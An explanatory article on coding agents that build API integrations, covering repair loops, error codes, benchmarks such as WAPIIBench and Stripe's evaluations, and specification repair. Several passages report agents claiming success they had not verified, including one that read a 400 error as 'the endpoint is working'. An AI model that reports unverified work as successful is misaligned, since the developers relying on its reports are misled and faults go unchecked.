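# Coding agents that build and repair API integrations from documentation: what they achieve and what people still have to review

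## What an API integration is and how an agent builds one

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A clinic's booking software can use one to add appointments to an online calendar, and a shop's website can use one to charge a card. An API integration is the code a program uses to communicate with a service through its API. It logs in, sends requests in the form the service accepts, translates data between the two systems and handles errors. Vendors who sell such code ready-made often call it a connector. Programmers have usually written integrations by reading the service's documentation, trying a request and correcting it until it works.

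Coding agents now do part of this work. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results in repeated steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and limits.

Figures from Stripe, a company whose API lets websites take payments, give some idea of how common the practice is. In its *Developer keynote* of April 2026, Stripe said that agents accounted for nearly 40% of the traffic to its documentation, up from less than 5% before agent traffic grew tenfold in 2025. Banna, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, repeats the 40% figure and adds that agents send 70% of the requests for API resources made through Stripe's command-line interface, a program that developers control by typing commands.

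These are Stripe's figures about itself, published while it was launching products for agents. Banna doesn't explain how Stripe tells an agent's request from a person's. Page requests are also a loose proxy for integrations, since an agent may fetch twenty pages where a programmer would read two, or fetch them to answer a question without writing any code. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for other companies, reports an even higher share. Yang (2026) attributes 66% of measured traffic to agents in July 2026, up from 15.2% at the start of the year. But that figure compares 213 million web requests by agents with 105 million page loads by people, which are not quite the same unit. The growth in agents' share is hard to doubt, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

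### Endpoints, specifications, tokens and test accounts

An endpoint is one operation of a web API, identified by a method and a URL. The method is a verb from HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers use, such as GET to read something or POST to create it. To create a calendar in Google Calendar, a program sends a POST request to the path `/calendar/v3/calendars`. The request carries values called parameters or fields, and Google requires only one here, the calendar's title. Every reply comes with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s usually mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s usually mean a fault at the service.

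Besides documentation for people, many services publish an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of the same API. According to IBM's *What is OpenAPI?*, the file lists the available endpoints, their parameters and the login methods. The OpenAPI Initiative, the Linux Foundation project behind the format, says a properly written specification lets people and computers understand a service without seeing its source code or watching its network traffic. IBM calls the file a contract "in spirit" because it describes what an API should do, but nothing in the format ensures that the running service matches the description.

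An integration also has to log in to the service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines a standard way for a program to act on someone's behalf without holding their password. The data's owner approves the access, and a server issues an access token, a string of characters that represents that approval. Each token has a lifetime and a scope, which limits what its holder may do. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's photos from another site without receiving the customer's password for that site. Other services use an API key, a long secret string that a developer copies from the account's settings page.

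Many services offer test accounts so that developers can try unfinished code without affecting real customers. These accounts are on the real service but hold no real customers, money or data. Stripe calls its version a sandbox and says that requests to it reach the company's actual infrastructure and get realistic responses. Tests can instead use a fixture, a saved response that they replay without calling the service. Fixtures are quick and give the same result every time, but a fixture from last year still produces last year's response after the service has changed.

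### One calendar, three requests

Commercial agents are large programs, and some are closed, so Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small one called Ark to show the mechanism. Its central loop takes 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the harness sends the model its standing instructions, the task and a record of recent steps. The model names one tool to use, such as one that reads a file or runs the tests, and the harness runs it and adds the output to the record. The model keeps no memory between passes, so it can act only on what the harness sends each time. The loop ends when the model chooses an action named "finish", or stops with an error when it reaches a maximum number of passes.

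Like other coding agents, an agent that builds integrations writes code, runs it, reads the error and revises. This cycle is called the repair loop, and it ends when a check called the stopping condition succeeds. An agent that builds integrations can also send requests to an outside service.

In an invented example, a dental practice wants its booking program to create a calendar named "Surgery 2" in an online calendar service. A developer gives the agent the service's documentation, a test account and a token, and tells it to stop once the service returns a success code and the new calendar's identifier.

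The agent writes and runs a function that sends a POST request to `/v1/calendar/create`. The model invented this plausible path, and the API returns 404 Not Found because it has no such endpoint. The agent then finds the correct path, `/v1/calendars`, in the reference pages, changes one line and runs the function again.

This time the service replies 403 Forbidden, with a message naming a missing permission, `calendars.write`. The path is now right and the service has recognised the token, but the token only allows reading calendars. Mozilla's *403 Forbidden* explains that a client should expect the same refusal if it repeats the request unchanged. Changing the function won't help either. If the program's code lists the permissions to request at login, the agent can add the missing one, but somebody with authority over the account still has to approve it. So the agent stops and reports what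 it needs. The developer opens the account settings, grants the permission and puts a new token where the program will find it.

The agent runs the function a third time, using the same code as for the second request. The service returns 200 and an identifier, which meets the stopping condition, so the loop ends.

Real services produce much the same messages. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a post on a Google developer forum, Perez (2024) asked for help with a 403 error that read "Request had insufficient authentication scopes." Google accepts any one of three scopes for creating a calendar, and their names suggest that they range from general access to calendars down to access only to those the app created. The broadest would clear the error as well as the narrowest, so whoever approves the request has to check which one the agent asked for.

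### Which errors need a person

Status codes are too coarse for an agent to rely on them to decide when to edit the code, as it might after a 404, and when to call a person, as it might after a 403. OpenAQ's *404 Not Found*, a help page for an air-quality database, gives two causes for a 404: the URL is wrong, or the identifier in it does not exist. Google's *Handle API errors* adds another, a calendar that the user has no access to. Mozilla notes that some servers deliberately send a 404 in place of a 403 to avoid confirming that something exists. An agent could therefore keep rewriting a correct path when the solution is for a colleague to share the calendar.

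Code can sometimes resolve a 403 without a person's help. Google returns one when a program has sent too many requests, which the program can fix by slowing down. The table groups common replies by remedy. All the causes except the missing permission come from Google's list.

| Reply | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | A field is missing or invalid | The agent corrects the request |
| 401 | The token has expired | The code obtains a new one; if that fails, a person logs in again |
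| 403 | Too many requests | The code waits, then tries again |
| 403 | The token lacks a permission | A person grants it |
| 404 | The identifier has never existed | The agent corrects it |
| 404 | The user has no access to the calendar | A person changes who may see it |
| 409 | The identifier is already in use | The code generates another, or updates the existing item |
| 500 | A fault at the service | The code waits, then tries again |

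Even the provider's advice needs some care. Google suggests exponential backoff for a 404, which means retrying after longer and longer waits, but this won't help if the agent made up the path.

How much a person has to do also depends on how the provider has built its account set-up. Banna writes in a Stripe post that agents can now write integrations independently, but that managing credentials and setting up accounts are often still too hard for them. Stripe has a commercial reason to say this, since the post advertises a product for those steps. The obstacle is still real, but providers can remove part of it. In a demonstration at the April keynote, an agent ran a single Stripe command that created a sandbox and stored its keys without anyone logging in. A person had been needed for this step only because the usual route went through a sign-up page.

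Other stops are deliberate. In the same keynote, Stripe showed a customer-service agent attempting a $250 refund on an account whose rules required approval above $100. The API returned an error in a fixed, machine-readable form. The agent read it and sent an approval request, and a person then approved the refund. Better tooling made approval easier to request, but a person still had to decide. The missing calendar permission is also a deliberate stop, because it would protect nothing if the service let an agent grant itself `calendars.write`.

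### Six meanings of "it works"

After the third request the agent would report that the integration works. That can mean at least six things, in rising order of difficulty.

1. The code compiles, or, in a language without a compiler, starts without an error. The function with the invented path already got this far.
2. The request obeys the specification. Its path, method and fields match what the API's description lists, and a program can check this without contacting the service.
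3. The live service accepts the request. The dental practice's second request met the specification and still failed here, for want of a permission.
4. The effect in the service is the intended one. Google, for example, makes whoever has logged in the owner of a new calendar. With a developer's token, the practice's calendar would belong to the developer, and the status code would be 200 all the same.
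5. The integration survives timeouts, repeats and changes. If the reply gets lost on the way and the program tries again, the practice may end up with two calendars. For payments, Prasad, Mak and Kurse (2026), in *Stripe evals*, count the handling of failed payments, subscription changes and webhook events (messages that the service sends when something happens) as part of building an integration well.
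6. It does what the business wants. Perhaps the practice needed a calendar for each dentist and not for each room.

A repair loop shows only that its stopping condition was met. The agent in the calendar example had to obtain a success code and an identifier, which is the third meaning, so it had no reason to check who owned the calendar. Valente's experiment shows the same gap in ordinary code. Ark, running on a small OpenAI model, solved eight of ten maintenance tasks, and in both failures the code passed the tests that the agent could see. In one, the program still raised the wrong kind of error when a customer record had no identifier. In the other, the agent had renamed a function but left another module calling it by the old name. Hidden tests caught both errors. The experiment had only ten tasks, each run once and none with network calls, so it can't show how often agents get integrations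 wrong.

The agent's own report of success is even weaker evidence. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*, Will Gaybrick had an agent put an application on the public internet, and the agent reported that it had succeeded. Gaybrick said agents can be "a bit overly optimistic," then opened a browser and confirmed that the page was there.

Documentation alone is enough to check only the second meaning, and only if it is complete, because that meaning is defined by the documentation. The compiler checks the first. To check the third, somebody has to send a request, since no reference page records which permissions a particular token has or whether the page is still accurate. Stripe gave an example in which an agent wrote a payment form before the developer had an API key. The code looked plausible, but the card field on the page was an empty rectangle and nobody could test the payment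 from end to end.

At the higher levels, documentation can help a programmer anticipate a problem but can't show whether it occurred. Google's reference page states who will own a new calendar, so a careful reader could foresee the problem but would have to check the account to see what happened. Error lists and published limits help a programmer prepare for timeouts and repeats, but not for changes the provider hasn't announced.

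The provider's documentation does not include what the business wants. In Stripe's demonstration, the agent chose a form that collects only card details without asking about the business's customers, many of whom were in the European Union, where people also pay in other ways. In a second run, with access to Stripe's own guidance and tools, the agent asked where the customers were, but a person still had to answer.

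## How far documentation carries a model: single API calls and faulty specifications

The agent in the calendar example invented a path, got a 404 and then found the right path in the reference pages. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models make this kind of mistake when they have no reference pages and only one attempt.

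### 395 requests from memory

The WAPIIBench benchmark contains 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four APIs. The chat service Slack accounts for 174, the project-management service Asana for 167, Google Calendar for 37 and Google Sheets for 17. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted the tasks and the correct request for each from the APIs' OpenAPI specifications. The researchers then reviewed all 395 by hand and fixed 58.

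One task is to create a calendar named "Example Calendar" in the Los Angeles time zone. The model receives this instruction as a comment in a short JavaScript program that stops where the request should begin, and it has to write the rest. The correct answer is a POST to `/calendar/v3/calendars` on Google's server with two fields, `timeZone` and `summary`. The `summary` field holds the calendar's title, so a model that writes the more obvious `title` has invented a parameter.

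The benchmark runs the model's code but intercepts the request before it leaves the machine, so a wrong request can't delete real data. The request passes only if its method, URL and all its arguments match those of the correct request. A separate check against the specification distinguishes a URL that doesn't exist from a real URL that belongs to another operation.

OpenAI's GPT-4o got 60% of the requests right. The best open model, one whose weights anybody can download, was the largest version of Meta's Code Llama, with 30%. When the program already contained the correct method and URL and the model had only to fill in the arguments, GPT-4o got 77% right and Code Llama 40%. In code that ran, between 14% and 39% of the open models' URLs did not exist in the API, compared with 9% of GPT-4o's.

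Several Qwen and Llama models scored zero on the harder version. The Qwen models mostly didn't continue the half-written line of code, and the Llama models left out the HTTP method, so almost none of their code would run. The zero scores therefore show little about whether the models had learned the APIs. One of them, a mid-sized Qwen model, scored 37% when the benchmark supplied the endpoint.

Most of the trouble was with URLs and parameter names. HTTP methods were much easier, and most of the open models whose code ran chose the right one more than 80% of the time. This is unsurprising because there are only five to choose from and two of them cover most tasks. When Code Llama got a parameter's name right, it also got the value right 84% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 95% of the time. Documentation lists the URLs and parameter names, so a model would probably do much better when given the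 relevant page.

WAPIIBench's scores are out of date because the models it tested are from 2023 and 2024. It also measures recall, which a coding agent with access to the reference pages doesn't have to depend on. Recall itself goes out of date, and agents sometimes recommend interfaces that Stripe has since replaced. The models couldn't see an error message and try again, so the benchmark corresponds to the first pass of a repair loop, without documentation. Its classification of errors is still more useful than its scores, because some of these errors would produce an error message from the real service and others wouldn't.

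### Putting the specification in front of the model

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, the same group (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues) tested two ways of using an OpenAPI specification to prevent these errors. They again used GPT-4o and older open models, so the results are evidence about the remedies more than about what current models can do.

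Retrieval adds documentation to the prompt. A program splits the specification into one piece per endpoint, finds the five pieces whose wording is closest to the task, and puts them before the model's instructions. The correct endpoint was among the five for 95% of the tasks.

Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A second program, which the researchers generate automatically from the specification, sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, so the model can choose only from the rest. Suppose every path in the dental practice's calendar service that begins with `/v1/calendar` continues with an `s`. A model that has written `/v1/calendar` then has to continue with an `s`, so it can't write the invented path from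 the earlier example. After the URL, the program allows only the parameters of that endpoint and prevents the model from closing the list until it has included every required one.

The researchers tested both remedies on the original 395 tasks and on 28 new ones they extracted from real programs on GitHub. The table gives the average change in the number of correct requests from open models.

| Remedy | 395 tasks, model picks the endpoint | 395 tasks, endpoint supplied | 28 GitHub tasks, model picks the endpoint | 28 GitHub tasks, endpoint supplied |
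|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | +113% | −3% | almost none | almost none |
| Constrained decoding | +209% | +143% | +69% | +18% |
| Both together | +332% | +111% | +74% | +14% |

These percentages are relative and slightly overstate the improvement. Each averages the models' individual gains, so a tiny model that starts at 3% and improves several times over raises the average a lot. In absolute terms, retrieval raised the average score from 13% to 22% when the model had to pick the endpoint. (Elsewhere the paper gives the relative gain as 100%, not 113%.) Constrained decoding brought the average score to 28%, or to 57% when the endpoint was supplied.

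The average model had the right page in its prompt 95% of the time and still got nearly four requests in five wrong. Retrieval cut the number of invented endpoints by 82% on the original tasks, but it also led the models to start adding optional parameters that the task hadn't asked for, apparently because the parameters were on the page. The clearest case is Asana's `opt_pretty`, which makes replies easier to read while debugging. Every Asana endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in all five retrieved pieces, and the models used it often. Maninger and colleagues suspect that models treat retrieved text as implicit guidance and try to use as much of it as they can.

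This would explain the −3%. Retrieval mainly helps a model find the endpoint, so when the test supplies the endpoint, that benefit disappears and the surplus parameters remain.

The benchmark marks a request wrong if it contains anything extra, even if the addition is harmless. With `opt_pretty`, Asana would still have done what the task asked and returned a tidier reply, so some of the apparent damage from retrieval is due only to strict marking. Other optional parameters could cause real problems. If a calendar service had an option to email every guest about a change, a request that included it would also obey the specification, but the dental practice's patients would get the emails.

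There is also reason to doubt that today's agents would behave this way. The open models in the test were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The prompt included an instruction to leave out unnecessary parameters. A model trained to follow instructions might well comply, though the follow-up provides no evidence either way.

The models had probably seen similar requests in training, which may explain why retrieval barely helped on the GitHub tasks. Programmers publish a lot of code for the common operations of popular APIs, and the models that produced working code averaged 47% without help. But there were only 28 tasks, so each one changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers selected them by hand from 277 files, discarding any in which they couldn't identify the API or find a specification for it.

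### What constraints cost, and whether they beat a better model

Constrained decoding has the better record of the two, and Maninger and colleagues recommend it "unconditionally", though their own results don't fully support that. On the GitHub tasks, 6 of 23 models did worse with constraints when they had to pick the endpoint. On the original tasks, the share of code that would run fell from 92% to 81%, perhaps because the constraints push a model away from its usual phrasing. Their prototype also cut one model's speed by between two thirds and three quarters, although they point to other software that applies constraints with almost no slowdown.

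A more practical obstacle is that the method needs to change the model's token probabilities, which the researchers could do with open models but not with GPT-4o. A developer who uses a commercial model may not be able to do this. The developer can still check each finished request against the specification and send any violation back to the agent as an error. This catches the same inventions after the request is written, but the agent then needs another pass through the loop.

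The follow-up also reports that Code Llama, an older open model, beat GPT-4o 72% to 59% when the test supplied the endpoint and Code Llama ran with constraints and GPT-4o without them. But GPT-4o had scored 77% on the same tasks in the first paper, which would have put it ahead. The follow-up calls the differences from the earlier results small and attributes them to minor changes in the prompt and the software, but GPT-4o's score fell by 18 points. If such changes can move a score that far, neither the ranking nor any single score can be trusted much, and comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between two.

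Combining both remedies gave the highest individual scores on the original tasks, 67% when the model had to pick the endpoint and 73% when it didn't. It also made the results less predictable, because some models handled the retrieved text badly even under constraints.

### Legal requests that are wrong

With constraints on, the models invented no endpoints or parameters, which the method guarantees by design. When the model chose the endpoint under these constraints, about 81% of the code ran but only 28% was correct. So roughly half of all requests ran and obeyed the specification but were still wrong.

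A specification describes every request that a service will accept, but the task calls for only one of them. In the example about the Los Angeles calendar, `timeZone` is an optional field, so a request that leaves it out is valid but creates a calendar without the time zone the user asked for. A request that names the wrong city is also valid, as is a request to a real endpoint that does a different job. GPT-4o chose the wrong existing URL more often than it invented one. In the first paper, 78% of its URLs were correct and 9% didn't exist, so the remaining 13% existed but were wrong.

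For an agent with a repair loop, valid requests that do the wrong thing are worse errors than invented URLs. An invented URL normally returns a 404, which prompts a repair, but a valid request may well return a success code and end the loop with the wrong calendar in the account.

Constraints also let some illegal requests through, because the rule that forbids them isn't in the machine-readable part of the specification. For example, Google Calendar's `maxResults` parameter sets how many entries a page of results may contain. Its written description limits this to 250, but the machine-readable part has no maximum, so the constraints would let a model ask for 500. Retrieval can help here, because a model with the description in its prompt might notice the limit, as a person reading it would.

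Constraints also reproduce any mistakes in the specification. If the file lists a wrong path, constrained decoding limits the model to the paths in the file, so it can't generate the correct one. Maninger and colleagues had to correct several errors in the published specifications by hand before running their first benchmark. For Slack, they also had to give Gemini extra instructions about API changes missing from the specification.

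### When the specification is wrong

In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) tested how much such errors matter in practice. They generated a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server from each of about 80 real OpenAPI specifications (the paper gives 80 in some places and 77 in others). MCP is a standard way for AI agents to use outside services, and an MCP server is a program that offers a service's operations to agents as tools they can call.

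The generator in this experiment is a fixed program, not an agent. It reads the specification, works out the API's address and login method, and writes one Python function for each operation. A person then fills in the credentials. The generator never reads the documentation, sends a trial request or revises its code after an error, and it always produces the same output from the same file. The results therefore measure how often the specification alone contains enough correct information to make a call work.

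The test was stricter than WAPIIBench because it sent requests to the live services, which WAPIIBench tasks never contact. The researchers tried 2,190 operations, including every operation from small APIs and a varied selection from large ones. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, call each tool, but they told it which tool to use and gave it valid inputs, so the test required little judgement. A call counted as a success only if the tool loaded, the service returned a success code and the intended effect was there, which is the fourth of the six meanings of "it works". After a request to create something, for instance, they sent another request to check whether the new item existed.

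By this standard 76% of the sampled tools worked. After automated repair of the specifications, 94.2% did.

The repair program, SpecFix, has two detection rules for each of three classes of defect. Class A covers login, class B covers the server's address, and class C covers headers, which are labelled lines of information sent with a request. The table illustrates all six rules with invented examples.

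| Class | In the documentation | In the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A: login | Every request needs an API key | No login method |
| A: login | Programs log in through OAuth | A user name and password as the login method |
| B: address | (the rule doesn't use it) | No server address |
| B: address | (the rule doesn't use it) | An address without `https://`, or with an unfilled placeholder such as `{region}` |
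| C: headers | Every request must carry a header with the customer's account number | No such header |
| C: headers | The word `Bearer` comes before the token | The token on its own |

All six mistakes are small, but each affects a whole API. If the specification omits the word `Bearer`, the service may reject every request that depends on it, even if the rest of the file is accurate. This helps explain the size of the improvement. Mastouri and colleagues traced failures to 20 defects of these kinds in 16 APIs, and the rise from 76% to 94.2% amounts to about 400 of the 2,190 operations.

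SpecFix doesn't attempt to fix two further classes of defect, D and E. These defects appear only when a program sends a request and examines the reply, so comparing two texts won't find them.

### How the repair works

SpecFix needs the specification and the URL of the official documentation. It first opens the documentation in an automated browser, because many documentation sites build their pages with JavaScript and a plain download would miss most of the text. It then expands collapsed sections, scrolls down to load the rest, and stores the result in a structured form.

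SpecFix then applies the six rules without using a language model. A rule for class A, for example, checks whether the documentation mentions login and the specification's list of login methods is empty. If both are true, SpecFix records the suspected defect with the relevant passage from each source.

SpecFix first uses a model at this stage, sending each suspected defect to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the two passages and the format that a valid correction must follow. The model decides whether the mismatch is real and, if so, returns the smallest correction that would remove it. An ordinary program then inserts that correction at the right place in the file, leaving the rest of the specification unchanged. SpecFix logs each change in a record that a person can inspect.

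This division of labour is sensible. Fixed rules do the searching, which prevents the model from rewriting parts of a long file that were already correct. The model interprets the prose, which rules do badly.

The 94.2% may not hold for other APIs, because the researchers designed SpecFix around the defects they found in these specifications and then tested it on the same specifications. The result shows that SpecFix works on the defects it was built to repair, but a new set of APIs might have a different mix. The researchers also left out endpoints that required a paid subscription, credentials from a particular country or an account they couldn't get, and login and access are where one would expect more problems.

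The method also depends on the documentation being right wherever it disagrees with the specification, but sometimes the documentation will be older. If a company changed its login method and updated the specification but not the tutorial, SpecFix could flag a correct specification, and GPT-4.1 would judge the case using the same outdated tutorial. If both sources contain the same error, there is no mismatch for a rule to detect. Only a request to the service can settle either case, so the rerun on live services is the most convincing part of the study.

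An agent with a test account would have some advantages over a fixed generator because it sees the API's replies. After a 401, it could look up the login instructions and add the missing word before the token. It might even deal with some defects of classes D and E. The experiment didn't test this, so the 76% is not an estimate of how often an agent would succeed with the same files.

### Which operations to offer

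Even a flawless specification lists everything the service can do, but not which operations a particular agent should have.

Mastouri and colleagues compared 42 official MCP servers with the specifications of the APIs behind them. The median server offered only 19% of the available operations. Across all 42 APIs, developers included about 7% of the operations that delete something, compared with 19% of those that only read.

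The researchers built these habits into the full version of their generator, which drops an operation when all of its categories are ones that developers commonly leave out, such as user management, account settings or deletion. This is a reasonable default, but it copies other developers' caution, and a dental practice that wants its program to cancel appointments may need an operation that the filter removes.

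### An action that the documentation didn't name

SpecFix could repair a specification because the correct information was usually somewhere in the documentation. In an experiment by Stripe, which the company describes in *Using AI agents to build Stripe-Salesforce integrations faster*, the documentation lacked some of the correct information.

Companies use Salesforce to track their customers and sales. Stripe makes a Salesforce app with more than 200 ready-made actions, such as creating customers, invoices and payments. Vishnu Samavedula, a product manager at Stripe, asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build a Flow that used this app. A Flow is Salesforce's term for an automated sequence of steps. When a salesperson closed a deal, this one had to create a Stripe payment page for the items sold and later copy the payment's status into the sales record.

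The app already had an action for the main step, `v02_CreateCheckoutSessions`, but Samavedula writes that the agent had no way to learn this from the public documentation. The agent also couldn't work out how to set up the login. It wrote a Flow anyway, which Salesforce rejected on deployment with the error "Callout from triggers not supported". The Flow also used wrong field names for the items sold and tried to write the payment status to a field that didn't exist. Getting the Flow to work took five more rounds over a couple of hours, mostly to fix problems the agent had introduced.

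Samavedula attributes these failures to the context, not the model. That seems right for the missing action, but the other errors have more mixed causes. Salesforce doesn't allow calls to an outside service while it is saving a record, so it rejected the Flow. Such calls have to wait until the save is complete, which the `AsyncAfterCommit` setting arranges. Stripe's documentation did contain this rule, but in a paragraph about Salesforce's usage limits, where a hurried human reader could easily have missed it too. Both better documentation and a more careful search would have helped.

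Stripe's documentation could not have listed the missing field, because companies add their own fields to Salesforce. The agent guessed, but with access to the company's Salesforce account it could probably have requested the list of fields before writing to one. It could also have found the name of the ready-made action, since a single query lists the app's actions, although Samavedula warns that an agent would then have to piece together the rules for using them.

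Stripe's remedy was a set of files written for agents. They give the exact name and inputs of each action. They also state each rule bluntly and give a reason for it, whereas the ordinary documentation explains the rules in passing. The core files total about 35,000 tokens, and the agent can look up particular details in a full catalogue of about 230,000 tokens.

Samavedula then repeated the task with the core files loaded. This time the agent used the right setting and called the app's ready-made action for creating a customer. The payment page needed more complicated inputs than a Flow handles well, so the agent wrote a small helper program around the correct Stripe action. The work took far fewer rounds and was done in minutes instead of hours.

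This test is much weaker than the other studies. It consists of one task, and Samavedula describes the figures as "directional numbers from my own usage, not benchmarks". Stripe also has an interest in the result, because it publishes the files and wants people to use its app. More seriously, the files include the rule that the agent broke in its first attempt. Its success on the second attempt therefore shows that it can follow a clear instruction about a known pitfall, but not how it would handle one that nobody at Stripe had yet encountered.

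For those cases, Samavedula suggests telling the agent to write each new discovery into the files, so that the next project starts with it. That could work well if somebody checks what the agent writes. A wrong note would do more harm than a wrong guess in a single project, because every later project loads the file. Even a correct note can become false when Stripe releases a new version of the app.

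After the successful run, the user still had to check details specific to the customer: the Stripe account name, the fields the Flow would read and write, and where it would record errors.

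## Stripe's benchmark: can agents complete a payment integration?

Samavedula's Salesforce Flow was one task, attempted by one person at Stripe. In March 2026, the company published a larger test of whether agents can complete a payment integration from start to finish. Liang and Ho's *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* describes how Stripe's product and support engineers came up with tasks a business might realistically face and built 11 coding environments around them.

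### Eleven projects with a test account

Each environment is a software project like one a business might already have, with code, databases and scripts, plus API keys for a Stripe test account. The agent works through an MCP server that gives it a terminal, a browser and a way to search Stripe's documentation. Stripe ran every model in the same harness, based on the open-source agent goose, so differences in score should come mostly from the models.

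A program called a grader marks the result. Most graders run the finished software by sending it API requests, operating its web pages automatically, or both. Some also inspect the test account. If the agent was supposed to complete a purchase, for example, the grader checks for a successful Checkout Session, the object in which Stripe records one customer's visit to a payment page. Finding the right object shows that the software had the intended effect in the service, which is the fourth meaning of "it works". This is a much harder test than WAPIIBench, which never sent its requests.

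The tasks come in three groups. In backend-only tasks, the agent works on server code, for example to migrate data or move to a new version of Stripe's API. Full-stack tasks add the web page that the customer sees, and the agent has to use the browser to finish them. The third group, which Stripe calls gym problem sets, are exercises that each cover a single product, such as subscriptions or Checkout, Stripe's ready-made payment page.

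In one full-stack task, the agent replaced an old card form with Checkout and then bought something on the new page to prove it worked. The instructions didn't name a payment method, and in one run the agent paid with Link, Stripe's digital wallet.

In the Checkout exercises, Stripe gave the agent 20 finished payment pages and asked which API request would produce each one. The agent had to read the products and quantities off the page, find the products' identifiers in the catalogue, and work out settings such as shipping charges and tax collection. One page had a drop-down menu of colours that showed its options only when opened. The best agent clicked through the menu and added the options to its answer.

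Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four full-stack tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two gym problem sets. The best runs averaged 63 turns, so these agents worked productively for far longer than the three requests in the calendar example. Stripe had deliberately chosen hard tasks and, based on mid-2025 models, had expected agents to struggle with full-stack work.

The two averages come from different models on different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show which model is better or which group of tasks is harder.

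### What an average of 92% hides

Liang and Ho write that for businesses that take payments, "a mostly correct integration is a failure". By that standard, the useful number is how many tasks the agent finished without a fault, which an average doesn't show. An average of 92% could come from three perfect tasks and one at 68%, or from four tasks at 92% each, in which case none of the integrations would be fit to use.

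The Checkout exercises have the same problem. Agents supplied over 80% of the correct parameters, but that figure doesn't measure how many requests were entirely right. A payment page with nine correct parameters and the wrong tax setting would still charge the wrong tax on every sale. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of ten parameters right, and the chances are independent, it has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of getting them all right. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share of perfect requests was probably higher.

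An average score can hide a failure on a particular task. In the *LLM benchmark* published by Paddle, a rival payment company, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 both average 87% over ten tasks. DeepSeek's lowest score is 75%. Gemini scored only 13% on moving a customer to a different subscription, though it scored at least 83% on every other task. Its code might suit a business that never changes subscriptions, but would be unusable for one that changes them every day.

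Stripe's sample also has only four tasks. A complete failure on one takes 25 points off the average, so a different four could easily have produced a rather different average.

Stripe has an interest in the outcome, because a high score advertises its API as easy for agents to use. It also thanks Anthropic, whose model did so well on the full-stack tasks, for working with it on evaluating agents. This doesn't mean the scores are wrong. Stripe reported failures as well as successes and released an initial set of the tasks for others to run. Early runs also exposed several errors in Stripe's documentation, which the company fixed. Some agents may therefore have used documentation that Stripe had corrected after watching other agents use it, and a smaller company's documentation might not get that attention.

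### An error mistaken for success

Liang thinks agents are weaker at checking their work than at writing code, according to InfoQ's July 2026 trade-press report *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation*. One of the benchmark's backend tasks illustrates this.

The agent had to upgrade Stripe's software development kit (SDK), a library of functions for calling the API. The new version was partly incompatible with the old one, so the agent had to adapt a small application without changing what it did. To check the result, some agents sent the application an identifier for a nonexistent customer and got a 400 error. Because Stripe had correctly rejected the identifier, one agent wrote "Good, the endpoint is working" and moved on to the next endpoint.

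The agent had some basis for its conclusion, since the 400 response showed that the application had started, the endpoint existed and the request had reached Stripe. But an incompatible upgrade often breaks the code that handles a successful response, and that code never ran.

Suppose the endpoint adds up what a customer pays each month. The new SDK has moved the price to a different part of the response, but the agent doesn't update the line of code that reads it. The table compares two possible tests.

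| Customer in the request | Reply if the upgrade is right | Reply if the agent missed the price |
|---|---|---|
| One who doesn't exist | 400 | 400 |
| One with subscriptions of $20 and $30 a month | 200, with a total of $50 | 500, or 200 with the wrong total |

The first test gives the same result whether or not the upgrade worked, so it can't show how the upgrade affects real customers. For the second test, the agent would have to create the customer and both subscriptions in the test account. Since the task was to preserve the application's behaviour, it should then call the endpoint before and after the upgrade and compare the totals. It would be sensible to add a cancelled subscription to check that the total still excludes it. The request with the nonexistent customer is also worth keeping, to check that errors look the same as before.

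The agents could have done this, because they had keys to a test account and permission to use it. In a more successful run, the agent did write scripts to create test data and used the data to check its work.

In the calendar example, the agent got an error when something was wrong. Here, it chose its own stopping condition, which a broken program could meet. More passes through the repair loop wouldn't have helped because the agent saw nothing to repair.

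### A form that lost focus

The other failure happened in the browser. In the task of replacing the old card form, agents had to submit the Checkout Session's identifier as proof of their purchase. One agent combined several browser actions in a single command and accidentally selected the frame around the payment form. The form lost focus, so it no longer received what the agent typed. The agent tried again, failed, decided it couldn't recover and ended the task.

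Refreshing the page or clicking outside the frame would have solved the problem. The new checkout may have worked correctly, but the agent failed the test because it had no completed purchase to submit. The full-stack scores therefore measure how well an agent uses a browser as well as how well it integrates an API.

For a business, giving up is the less worrying of the two mistakes, because a person who looks at the unfinished task can complete the purchase in a minute. If an agent misreads a 400 response and reports success, nobody has a reason to check.

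### Working code on an older interface

An integration can pass every test and still use a poorly chosen interface. At Stripe's April keynote, Michelle Bu, who leads its API design, said the company's data showed that agents "consistently default" to an interface called PaymentIntents. A PaymentIntent tracks a single payment, and the business's code must calculate how much to charge. In 2025 Stripe released a simpler alternative that combines its ready-made form fields with Checkout Sessions and handles tax and pricing as well as the payment. In one of Bu's trials, an agent setting up subscriptions suggested an even older interface, which Stripe had deprecated in 2019.

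Bu blamed outdated training data, probably from open-source projects, old Stripe documentation and perhaps an old Reddit thread. This seems likely, since an older interface appears in far more published code than one released last year. She also pointed out that agents can quickly copy the same outdated choice into thousands of projects. If some of that code becomes public, it could enter the training data of later models and make the outdated choice harder to eliminate.

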